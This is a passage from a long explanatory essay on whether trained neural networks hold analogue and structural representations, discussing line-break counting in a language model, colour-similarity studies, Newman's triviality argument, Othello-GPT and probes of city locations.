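The vectors at the line breaks represent the width of earlier lines on a separate curve. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the two curves. An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by one learned matrix and the vectors at earlier positions by another, then compares the results. Without these matrices, the direction for a count of 42 is most similar to the direction for a width of 42, and the similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After the multiplication, the direction for each count aligns almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. The same matrices work for every width, so the head attends strongly to the earlier line break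 whenever the current line is nearly full.

A single boundary head would not distinguish all distances to the end of the line. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model has several boundary heads, each with a different offset, and their summed outputs form a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced.

Late in the network, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If the two numbers are plotted as coordinates, a straight diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers derived such a boundary from averaged vectors and tested it on real text, where it had an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen place with a line break ranks above one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some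 of the error arose because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next word. The researchers also expect that words made of several tokens require a further mechanism, which they did not find.

### What the interventions showed

To test whether the model uses the counting curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the activation vectors that lies in the curve's directions. Prediction became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

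They then changed the count in the aluminium example. If a is the activation vector, and μ(c) is the average vector for a count of c, the altered vector is

a′ = a − μ(42) + μ(c).

They tried a range of values for c, making the change at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution in the vectors for characters remaining also changed the prediction.

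The third intervention changed the text rather than the network. In files that list changes to computer code, the string "@@" is a marker that can be a sensible place to start counting from. When the researchers put it into the aluminium text without changing the length of the line, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break, which had originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried in the same places had only a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones common in code, disrupted the prediction badly. The disruption was generally greater when the counting heads attended more to the pair.

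The substitution gives the best evidence that the curve carries the count, because it changes the count's vector while the words stay the same. The "@@" test shows that the system can get the count wrong in a way that its mechanism explains. However, all of this evidence comes from one model, and the averages for a given count may also reflect other things that vary with it, such as the number of tokens in the line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* gives some support from openly available models, where it applied the line-wrapping test and also found features that are most active at particular positions in the line. It reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

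### Which property varies?

Maley's definition requires a property whose amount rises and falls with the count. A single feature's activation doesn't qualify, because it rises and then falls as the count increases. A feature that is active from 35 to 55 can have the same activation at 38 and at 52. Maley nevertheless includes neurons of this kind among his analogue examples, such as cells in the visual system that fire fastest when a line is at a certain angle and more slowly as it tilts either way. They can fit his definition if the quantity they represent is how close the line is to that angle. By the same reasoning, a feature of Haiku's could be an analogue representation of how close the count is to 45, but not of the count itself.

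Length along a direction fits the definition much better. The linear probe found a direction along which the vectors extend further as the count rises, at least on average and to within some resolution. But Maley's definition only classifies things that are already representations, and he says that calling something a representation requires separate grounds. The interventions provide such grounds for the six-dimensional subspace, but not for the probe's direction in particular. The boundary heads also rely on rotating the curve, which is impossible in one dimension. If the count and the line width were each a single number, comparing them would mean multiplying them, and the product would keep growing with the count and have no special value when the line is full.

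The remaining possibility is position on the curve, measured as the distance along it from the vector for a count of 1. This distance always grows with the count, but the same would be true of any 150 points, even random vectors, if someone drew a curve through them in the order of the counts. The order may therefore come from the person describing the system, as it does with Maley's heights of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres.

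Haiku's curve avoids this problem because neighbouring counts have neighbouring vectors. Someone given the 150 averages without labels could largely work out their order from the distances between them, though not which end was the start. The boundary heads also treat the whole curve uniformly, using one pair of matrices to move every count forward by a small amount. Maley already accepts the angle of a clock hand, which is a position on a circle and likewise needs a starting point and a direction. His definition should therefore admit position on a curve, which is the property that best fits how the model computes.

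The other accounts lead to different conclusions. Goodman's density condition fails because character counts are whole numbers, with none between 42 and 43. For Lewis, position on a curve is far from basic, since calculating it takes a great deal of arithmetic on the activations of many units, and on a digital chip each activation is itself a pattern of bits. Maley's account is the most useful of the three here because it depends on how the vehicles vary with the count, which researchers can measure.

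### Small noise and small errors

Shea calls a family of representations organised when similar vehicles carry similar contents. His main example is a neuron whose firing rate represents a number of objects. Random disturbances shift the rate a little, but nearby rates represent nearby numbers, so an animal choosing the larger of two collections will usually still choose correctly. An organised family also extends to new cases. Honeybees signal the distance to nectar by the number of waggles in a dance, and the same mechanism would work for a distance that no bee had signalled before.

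Binary numerals lack this tolerance. Flipping the last digit of 101010, which is 42, gives 43, while flipping the first gives 10, so disturbances of the same size cause errors of 1 and 32. Giving each count its own direction at right angles to all the others would be no better, because every count would be equally far from every other. Noise strong enough to turn 42 into 43 could just as easily turn it into 110. But small errors are common in an organised code, whereas a code with well-separated vehicles can be free of errors until the noise is strong.

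On Haiku's curve, the advantage should hold only for moderate noise. A small push along the curve changes the count slightly, but a push across the gap between two turns could change it a lot. Winding the curve more tightly separates neighbouring counts but can also bring distant ones closer together.

A small error in the count can also cause a wrong decision. In the aluminium example, the word takes the line to 51 characters. If the model estimated the count at 41 instead of 42, the word would seem to fit exactly. For "tin", the model would break the line wrongly only if its estimate were at least six too high.

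Gurnee and colleagues did not test tolerance of noise, and they list how the model handles uncertainty in its counting among the things they did not study. They found that probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters, which they took as a sign of some noise in the representation. But this measures the probes' error and doesn't show what errors the model would make if the noise increased.

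A direct test would add random vectors of gradually increasing size to the activations within the six dimensions. At each size, the researcher could try next words of different lengths and infer the count the model was using from the length at which it starts to break the line. If the claim is right, the error in that count should grow slowly at first and become large only once the noise is big enough to reach another turn of the curve. If the later layers instead treated the curve as a set of separate regions, like the ten in Shea's example, small amounts of noise would have no effect unless they pushed a vector across a boundary.

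The test would also need a comparison, because a network might resist noise for other reasons, such as having several heads with similar functions. One could train two small networks on the line-break task, supplying each count as a fixed vector. The first network's vectors would follow a curve in order of count, while the second would use the same vectors assigned to counts at random. The distances between points would be the same in both, so if the second network made larger errors under the same noise, the difference would be due to the arrangement.

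## Colour words: similarity among representations and similarity among things

On Haiku's curve, neighbouring counts have neighbouring vectors. Vectors for colour words might be arranged similarly, even in a model trained only on text. The activation vector for the word "orange" could be closer to the vector for "red" than to the one for "blue", even though the vector itself isn't orange. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman looked for this kind of match between relations among representations and relations among things in an experiment on the shapes of American states.

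### The shapes of states

Shepard and Chipman looked for a second-order isomorphism between mental representations and things, in which relations among the representations match relations among the things. On this view, the state that represents a square should be more like the state for a rectangle than like the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon, but it need not be square. A first-order isomorphism is a match between a single thing and its representation, as in the old view that a mental image represents a thing by resembling it, so that the image of a square is itself square. Shepard and Chipman thought that such an inner copy would only postpone the problem, because something in the brain would still have to recognise the copy.

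They chose 15 states, which make 105 pairs, and asked people to rank the pairs by how similar their shapes were. The participants first saw only the names, so they had to imagine the shapes. Later they did the same task with drawn outlines. The two rankings were almost the same, and both reflected identifiable properties of the actual outlines.

The relations among imagined shapes therefore matched the relations among visible ones, and this could be found without observing an image in a brain. But the match is weak evidence about the vehicles, because a person who remembered only a list of facts, such as that Colorado is a rectangle, might produce a similar ordering.

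Shepard's later work on rotation has the same strength and the same limit. People judged whether two pictures showed the same object from different angles, and the time they took increased linearly with the angle between the two views. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, points out that this result does not depend on any theory of what the parts of the mental representation are.

### Correlating two sets of distances

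Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, extends this comparison to any two systems in which one can measure distances between items. For n items, the researcher computes the distance V(i, j) between the vehicles for every pair and the distance W(i, j) between the things. Each list has n(n − 1)/2 entries, and the score is the correlation between the two lists:

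RSA = corr(V(i, j), W(i, j)), over all pairs with i < j.

Many studies correlate the ranks of distances rather than the distances themselves, because equal distances in a network need not correspond to equal differences between things.

Suppose that a network's vectors are (0, 0) for red, (1, 2) for orange, (6, 3) for green and (5, 0) for blue, and that people have rated the difference between each pair of colours from 0 to 10. All of these numbers are invented.

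| Pair | Rated difference | Rank | Distance between vectors | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 1 | 0 |
| green, blue | 4 | 2 | 3.16 | 2 | 0 |
| orange, green | 5 | 3 | 5.10 | 5 | 4 |
| red, blue | 7 | 4 | 5.00 | 4 | 0 |
| red, green | 8 | 5 | 6.71 | 6 | 1 |
| orange, blue | 9 | 6 | 4.47 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14. Spearman's rank correlation for m pairs without ties is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. Kendall's correlation, another common choice, compares the rows two at a time. The two lists agree on which distance is larger in 11 of the 15 comparisons and disagree in 4, so the correlation is (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. The same agreement between lists can look weaker in a study that uses Kendall's measure.

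Four colours are too few for either figure to mean much. There are 24 ways to pair the four vectors with the four colours, and eight of them give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.6. Swapping red's vector with orange's, and green's with blue's, raises the correlation to 0.83. Researchers therefore shuffle the pairing many times and check how often a random pairing correlates at least as well as the real one. With 18 colours there are 153 distances to match, and a random pairing is much less likely to get most of them in the right order.

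Two systems can agree about individual items without agreeing about how those items relate to each other. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model judgements of sentences and found fairly strong agreement on individual sentences, but much weaker agreement under representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the patterns of similarity among sentences.

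### Colour in models trained on text

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied RSA to colour in three early transformer models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the models' representations with CIELAB, a space whose three coordinates give a colour's lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB approximates how different they look to people.

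In an earlier survey, 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour samples. Abdou and colleagues took the 18 most common terms and assigned each the average CIELAB position of the samples people had given that name. They collected the models' vectors for the same terms in several ways, including from random web sentences and controlled sentences of the form "the skirt is red".

With random sentences, the best layer of BERT had a Kendall correlation of 0.26 with CIELAB, and the best layer of ELECTRA had 0.25. No correlation was significant after the researchers shuffled the colours. In smaller versions of BERT, the best correlation ranged from 0.08 in the smallest to 0.16 in the largest of these.

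Simpler methods also recovered some of the structure. The correlation was 0.23 for fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and 0.17 for statistics on which words occur within three words of each colour term. Abdou and colleagues conclude that the large models encode the structure of colour markedly better than simple statistics. The advantage over fastText is small, though, especially since each large model's figure comes from its best-performing layer.

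Patterns of word use must therefore contain part of the structure. The match was weaker for terms often used in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and stronger for terms that often modify a noun directly. This makes sense if writers who see colours apply similar colour words to similar things, and if colour words in fixed phrases often don't describe how anything looks.

The paper also reports a linear map that predicted CIELAB positions from the vectors. After subtracting a control's score, the map accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation. This looks much better than the RSA result but is weaker evidence about how the words' vectors are arranged. The vector for each colour sample was an average of the term vectors, weighted by how many people had used each term. Even if 18 random vectors replaced the real ones, the averages would still carry the proportions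 in which people used the terms, and similar colours get similar proportions. The map's score could therefore come from these proportions. The control does not rule this out, because it shuffled the samples' colours rather than the terms' vectors. The co-occurrence statistics scored almost as well as the models on the linear map, which fits this explanation.

More recent models don't show a clearly stronger match. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) studied five text-only models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and one model that also takes images. It used descriptions that people had given to colour samples in ten languages, such as "dark green", and averaged each description's token vectors. Its main measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which turns distances into similarities, centres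 both tables and adds up the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated tables, but its values can't be compared with Kendall's correlation.

On samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models had average peaks of 0.20 to 0.26, and their values fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. In three of the models the peak was at the embeddings, before the first layer, although the abstract places it in intermediate layers.

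Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB far better than those without one, such as "dull teal". In the four models that had the full English set, the match peaked at 0.31 to 0.40 with a basic term and 0.07 to 0.10 without. Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic terms anchor descriptions to regions of colour space. But "dark green" and "light green" also share a word, so their averaged vectors would be similar even if the vector for "green" were random. The match peaks at the embeddings, as one would expect if shared words produced much of it. Assigning a random vector to each token would test this. The paper's shuffled and random baselines scored near zero, but they don't test it, because they break the link between descriptions and colours altogether. The 18 terms that Abdou and colleagues used are single words, so shared words cannot explain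 their result.

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four open models hex codes instead of colour words. A hex code such as #9B081A specifies amounts of red, green and blue light. They compared the distances between vectors with human judgements of similarity. In Llama 3 8B, a two-dimensional plot of the distances looked like a colour wheel at the layer with the best match. In all four models, the match was weak in early layers, strengthened in later ones and then faded, though in Qwen 3 4B it briefly recovered before fading again.

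The two studies found the peak at different depths, probably because their inputs differ. "Red" has a learned embedding, whereas the model has to interpret a hex code from several characters. The code also supplies the colour's coordinates, so the hex-code result shows that a model can turn numbers into an arrangement like the human one. This is different from having learned that arrangement for words.

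Models trained only on text recover some of the structure of human colour similarity, but the match for words is modest and much of it may already be present in simple facts about word use. None of these experiments altered a vector to see whether the model's answers about colour changed. Loyola and colleagues report that probes classify colours better from layers with a better match. But only 15 of the 120 correlations they tested were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold.

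### Networks with different units

Comparing distances also bears on an older dispute about whether two minds, or two networks, can mean the same thing. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended state-space semantics, the view that an activation vector's content depends on its position relative to other vectors in the space of possible activations. Colour was one of his examples, since one can describe each colour as a position in a three-dimensional space. On this view, two people share a concept if they have vectors in similar positions.

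Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that "similar positions" makes sense only if the two people have the same space, and therefore the same dimensions. Comparing units cannot establish that the dimensions are the same, because people have different numbers of neurons with different connections. Matching dimensions by what they represent, such as brightness, assumes an account of when two representations have the same content, which the theory was supposed to provide.

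Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 that the spaces can be compared even if their dimensions differ. There is no distance between a vector of three numbers and a vector of five, but we can measure the distances between each network's own vectors for red, orange, green and blue, then correlate the two lists of distances. They trained small networks to sort colours into categories, varying how the input encoded the colours and how many units lay between input and output. The networks' distances were highly correlated despite these differences.

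This answers the objection about dimensions but leaves part of Fodor and Lepore's question unanswered. Calculating the correlation requires pairing the vectors of one network with those of the other. Laakso and Cottrell paired vectors from the same colour sample, so the pairing came from each network's connection to its input. In the four-colour example, the best pairing by distance alone was wrong. A perfectly even colour circle would have no single best pairing by distance, since rotating or flipping the circle changes none of its distances.

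Real colour similarity is less regular, so distances alone may sometimes be enough to find the right pairing. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, describe work by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who compared sixteen networks with human colour judgements. They used RSA and a method that aligns two sets of points using only the distances within each set. Their results suggest that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, comes closest to the fine detail of human colour similarity. But even a correct pairing would not explain why the vectors are about colours rather than anything else with the same pattern of similarities.

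Systems of representation can also resemble one another without closely matching human perception. Loyola and colleagues compared the distances among a model's vectors for colours in one language with the distances among its vectors for the same colours in another. In the embeddings, the average CKA between languages ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across models, far above the overall match with CIELAB.

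### Newman's triviality problem

If structure alone determined content, representation would be far too easy to find. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman made the underlying argument in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the external world. In the terms used earlier for mappings, the argument is as follows.

1. Let Y be a set of n things with a relation S among them, and let X be any set with at least n members.
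2. Choose n members of X and pair each with a different member of Y. Call this pairing f.
3. Define a relation R on the chosen members of X by stipulating that R(x₁, x₂) holds if and only if S(f(x₁), f(x₂)) holds.
4. In set theory, a relation between two items is just a set of ordered pairs, so R exists as soon as the members of X do.
5. The pairing f preserves the relation in both directions, because step 3 defined R that way. It is therefore an isomorphism between the chosen members of X and Y.

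We could pair a key, a coin, a spoon and a stamp from a drawer with red, orange, green and blue, and define the "drawer distance" between any two objects as the rated difference between their colours. The key and the coin would then be 2 apart, and the spoon and the stamp 4. The RSA score would be a perfect 1, although the objects have nothing to do with colour. If we claim only that some relation among the objects mirrors the colours, we are claiming only that there are at least four objects. Likewise, Isaac explains that if we knew only that the world has some structure or other, we would know only how many things it contains.

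The usual reply is to restrict which relations count. Russell, in a letter to Newman, pointed to relations that we can perceive directly and that may also hold in the world. Rudolf Carnap appealed to natural relations that we experience, and David Lewis to relations that are objectively more natural than others. Isaac thinks it is enough to decide which relations are relevant before looking for a match, and to have some reason to expect one, such as a mechanism that produces it. On this view, the relations need no special metaphysical status.

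He illustrates this with numbers. The whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one to one, but no pairing preserves their usual order, because there is another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that a pairing would preserve, but the question was about the usual order.

RSA meets the first of Isaac's requirements when the researcher chooses the measure of distance in advance. No one can then adjust the distances between activation vectors to fit the colours, and the shuffled comparisons show that a match can fail. The second requirement is plausibly met too, since the models learned from text written by people who see colours.

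Even after restricting the relations, a researcher must choose whether to measure distance in a straight line or only by the angle between vectors, which layer to take the vectors from, and whether to use all of their dimensions or only some. Each option is reasonable, but someone who tries enough of them and reports the best result will find matches more easily than the restriction suggests.

A match can also reflect a different structure from the one being tested. Igali and Shamoi compared image-trained models with 86 overlapping colour categories that came from a survey of 2,496 people. Since colours in the same category also tend to be close together in CIELAB, they used a partial correlation to remove the effect of CIELAB distance:

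p = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)).

Here r₁ is the correlation between the model and the categories, r₂ between the model and CIELAB, and r₃ between the categories and CIELAB. If r₂ is 0.5 and r₃ is 0.8, an r₁ of 0.4 gives a partial correlation p of 0, which means that the model's correlation with CIELAB accounts for its correlation with the categories. For OpenCLIP, the correlation with the categories was 0.44, but the partial correlation was about zero. For the larger of two models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.47. This method controls only for structures that researchers think to include.

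Even if a match survives every control, the system might not use it. In *Second Order Isomorphism*, Choe (2002) objects that relations among representations do nothing unless something in the system evaluates them, and that adding a further representation of the relation only moves the problem. Many philosophers therefore also require that the system exploit the match.

### Is analogue first-order and structural second-order?

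Analogue representation might seem to be first-order, because a thermometer appears to match one height with one temperature, and structural representation second-order, because a map matches relations with relations.

The thermometer does not fit this scheme. A height of 20 millimetres does not resemble 10 degrees, and taken alone it could stand for any temperature. The instrument is analogue because taller columns stand for warmer temperatures, which relates several heights to several temperatures. Maley's definition also involves comparing two values of the quantity at a time. The mercury does have a first-order match with the air, since both are at the same temperature, but people read only the height of the column. A paint sample is a better example of first-order representation, because a customer uses the red of the card to choose red paint.

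The map is also hard to classify. Colorado and its outline on a map are both nearly rectangular, so the outline has a first-order match with the state. But the shapes match because the distances among points on the outline are proportional to the distances among the corresponding points on the border. The match is first-order if we treat Colorado as one item and second-order if we treat it as many points.

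The thermometer and the map differ in whether their vehicles exist at the same time. A thermometer shows one height at a time, so comparing two readings requires a record or memory of the earlier one. The marks on a map are all present at once, so a reader can measure the distance between any two. Colour vectors can be like either. If a text mentions orange but not blue, the model may not compute a vector for "blue", in which case only the researcher compares the two. If the text mentions both, both vectors are present and the model could compare them. A second-order match with human colour similarity is possible in either case, so finding one does not establish that the model has a structural representation of colour.

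## A board game and a map: structural representation and the use of structure

A navigator can plan a voyage on a chart because distances on the chart stand for distances at sea. Philosophers who defend structural representation think that brains, and perhaps trained networks, rely on internal structures in a similar way. The colour experiments found a partial match between relations among vectors and relations among colours, but none tested whether a network relies on that match. Experiments on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and on language models that complete sentences about cities, come closer to testing this.

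### From resemblance to use

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of the world in its head and try out actions on it. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, traces the idea through later philosophy. Chris Swoyer supplied a useful term, "surrogate", in 1991. An engineer can use a scale model as a surrogate for an aircraft by reasoning about the model and then applying the conclusion to the aircraft.

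Robert Cummins gave a computational version of structural representation in 1989, which Facchin explains in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* with the example of a shop. A computer in state s that receives input i moves to a new state o = f(i, s). If s stands for 12 shirts in stock, i stands for 5 shirts sold, and f subtracts i from s, then o stands for the 7 shirts that remain. The step from one state to the next mirrors the change in stock, so the program can simulate the shop.

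In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asked what job a state must do to count as a representation. We can explain how a kidney filters blood without supposing that any part of it represents something, so calling a brain state a representation ought to add something to the explanation. Ramsey thought internal models pass this test because they stand in for the things they model. He thought receptors, which are states that merely respond to a stimulus, fail it, and that most neural networks contain only receptors.

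Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie had already defended the opposite view of networks in 2004. They applied Shepard and Chipman's idea of second-order resemblance to the whole space of a network's possible activation vectors, which they compared with the categories the network learns to distinguish. Morgan agrees that trained classifiers have such a structure, since distances between their activation patterns reflect relations among the categories.

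Resemblance alone cannot make something a representation, however, since everything resembles itself but few things represent themselves. A map of the New York subway might also match the connections among some group of neurons, and Newman's argument shows how easily such matches arise. Ramsey replies that the behaviour under study determines what a structure models. A theory of how rats find their way home concerns the rat's surroundings, so the rat's internal map represents those surroundings and not a group of stars that happens to match it. Morgan objects that on this view a rat's map had no definite content until scientists began to study rats.

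Most philosophers in this debate now appeal to how the system itself uses the structure. Gallistel, for example, requires that the things represented cause variations in the structure, and that the structure guide the animal's behaviour towards those things. A rat that follows its map gets home only if the map matches the layout of its surroundings, whether or not the map also matches the arrangement of the stars.

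*Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea, 2013) describes a music class that shows how a correspondence can be useful. Parents and children sit in a circle in pairs, so the order of the children matches the order of the adults. Someone who wants to know which adult is to the right of a certain mother can look at which child is to the right of her child. Most other ways of pairing the children with the adults would give the wrong answer.

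### Place cells and the shorter route

Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) makes use a definite requirement. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, sets out the account in three conditions:

1. A mapping from the vehicles to the things matches V with H in both directions.
2. Some component of the system is sensitive to V.
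3. The correspondence and the sensitivity together explain how the system succeeds at its task.

The standard example of structural representation comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell there fires most when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, so co-activation between cells corresponds to nearness between places. The cells' physical positions don't match the layout of the surroundings, since two cells that lie side by side are no more likely to stand for nearby places than any other two.

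Before a rat sets off, its place cells can fire in the order it will pass through the places. Suppose it has cells for its nest, a log, a pond, a stone and some food. The nest cell activates the log cell, which activates the food cell, making a sequence of two steps. The nest cell also activates the pond cell, which leads to the food cell through the stone cell, making a sequence of three. If a part of the brain responds to the length of a sequence and selects the shorter one, the rat will go by the log.

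The choice is good only if co-activation corresponds to nearness. If someone rewired the links at random but left each cell firing at its own place, the rat would still register where it was but would choose its routes badly. It could also make a mistake with its wiring intact, for instance if a new wall separated the log from the food.

The claim that rats choose routes by comparing sequences is still a hypothesis. Recordings show ordered firing before a run, and several models of route planning rely on it, but Artiga, following Shea, only supposes that rats select the shortest sequence.

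The second condition excludes matches that have no effect. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams repeats Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to preserve some relation among things outside the brain, but they represent nothing because no process in the brain responds to them.

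An orderly arrangement can also exist for a reason unrelated to representation. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. This may save energy, because cells that need strong connections can use short ones. If that is the only reason, Artiga argues, moving some of the cells while keeping their connections would not make the animal see any worse. The area would be laid out like a map, but the brain would not use this layout.

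### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", where the letter gives the column and the number the row. The lists did not include the rules or any picture of the board.

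The first four moves show what the network would have to work out to follow a game. D4, D5 and E5 are three of the four central squares, which hold discs from the start.

| Position | D4 | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white | black | white |
| Black plays F5 | white | black | black |
| White plays D6 | white | white | black |
| Black plays C3 | black | white | black |
| White plays D3 | white | white | black |

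The disc on D4 changes colour twice, although no move in the list names that square. The network gave high probabilities to legal moves, even though Othello has far too many possible positions for it to memorise. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the network's activation vectors, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

This result could arise even if the network does not represent the board. The vectors might record only the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules of Othello during its own training and computes the position from the moves. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this possibility and answer it by citing the interventions by Li and colleagues, who edited the activation vectors so that a probe would read a different position. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This worked even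 for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce.

The table shows why such an edit is informative. After Black plays C3, White can play D3 only because D4 is black and lies between D3 and White's disc on D5. If a researcher edits the vector so that it represents D4 as white, the network should stop treating D3 as legal, even though it has received the same moves. We would not expect this change from a network that had stored only the moves.

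Li and colleagues' successful probes were small neural networks, while linear probes did much worse. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes work well if they classify a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. In the table, D4 is white both before and after White plays D6. Before the move it belongs to the player about to move, and afterwards it belongs to the opponent, because it is then Black's turn.

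A linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, because it can only add weighted numbers and the colour depends on a product. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1, and no weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases. If the vectors encode m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can therefore read either one but not the colour. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour, while the network encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

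A linear probe can compute very little, so its success makes it much less likely that the probe is working out the board position itself. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses the representation to predict moves. It is weaker evidence that the representation is structural. The interventions changed what the vectors indicated about individual squares, and 64 separate indicators, one for each square, could produce the same results. The network's later layers must treat D4 as lying between D3 and D5, but that information could be in the layers' weights, without any relation among the vehicles for the three squares that mirrors the squares' positions.

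### Cities, dates and capitals

Goldstein and Levinstein report that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a map in ordinary language models by training linear probes on the activation vectors that Llama-2 models compute for the names of places and events. The probes recovered locations and dates across several kinds of place and differently worded prompts. In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe's outputs for places it had not seen in training form a recognisable map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single units whose activation tracks position or date.

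If the vectors extend further along a direction as latitude increases, and the model uses that direction to represent latitude, then it fits Maley's definition of analogue representation. But a probe can read latitude from the direction even if the model doesn't use it. The probe's outputs look like a map because the researchers trained it on real coordinates and plotted the results on a plane. To test whether the model uses the arrangement, researchers need to change it and check whether the model's own outputs change.

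Chen and colleagues did so in 2023 with two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes for latitude and longitude, then pushed the vector for a city towards or away from the values that the probe associated with its true position. The models then completed sentences of the form "Tokyo is located in the country of". Pushing the vectors away from the true position made the answers much worse. Pushing them closer helped only a little, which the researchers attributed to the models already performing near their best.

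General damage could explain the same pattern. An activation vector carries much more than location, and a large enough push in almost any direction might ruin the answer, whereas a push towards values the model already has would do little. A better test would move the vector for Tokyo to Lima's position and check whether the model now answers "Peru". If it gave no sensible answer, the push would have destroyed information without showing that the model uses positions.

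Even that experiment would concern individual positions. For a structural representation, the model's operations must respond to relations between positions, such as the distance or direction from one city to another. Williams finds a better candidate in a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who examined how models answer questions about capitals after seeing an example. Certain layers get from Poland to Warsaw by adding a vector to the current one. When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, an output that would have been "China" became "Beijing", and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu".

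The same displacement therefore stands for the same relation across many countries, and the model's output depends on it. The insertion often moved the right capital up the model's ranking without making it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. It worked more often for some other relations, such as turning a verb into its past tense. The study does not show how the model arrives at the displacement. Williams suggests that the model might compare the vectors for France and Paris in the example, perhaps partly through attention, and apply the difference to Poland.

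### Good predictions from a bad map

Suppose a driver in some town can turn any way at almost every corner. A program that permits every turn will rarely be wrong about whether the next turn is possible, although it has no map. Accurate predictions of the next step are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying layout.

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues developed stricter tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. Let s and t be two sequences of moves. In the simplest description of the system, they lead to the same state if and only if, for every continuation u,

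s followed by u is valid exactly when t followed by u is valid.

On a grid of streets, "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same corner, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different corners, the model should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. A program that permits every turn would pass the first test but fail the second, because it never rejects a continuation.

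Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Othello, navigation and logic puzzles. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the models did well on existing measures but differed in how coherent their internal models were. For the navigation task, the researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers almost always proposed legal turns, but the maps that the researchers reconstructed from these outputs contained streets that don't exist. The transformers also made many more errors when forced to take detours. Those trained on random routes did much better than those trained on the shortest routes, perhaps because random routes cover parts of the city that efficient drivers avoid.

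Vafa and colleagues reported a related failure in 2025. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' positions accurately, but after further training to predict the forces on them, it did not recover Newton's law of gravitation.

One reply is that a poor map is still a map. On a common view, which Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder summarised in 2023, a structural representation explains success when success depends on how closely the structure resembles its target. This allows for partial resemblance. For example, a chart with an imaginary island can still guide a ship through the rest of the sea. The reply works if the errors are local and the model navigates better where its map is better, but it fails if the model predicts turns equally well in the parts of the city where its reconstructed map is nonsense, because something other than the map must then explain its success.

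The planetary result is less conclusive. Kepler described the orbits accurately before Newton explained them by a force, so a model could represent the shape of an orbit and use it to predict positions without representing forces. Further training also shows which new tasks a model learns easily, which may not reveal everything the model relied on in the original task.

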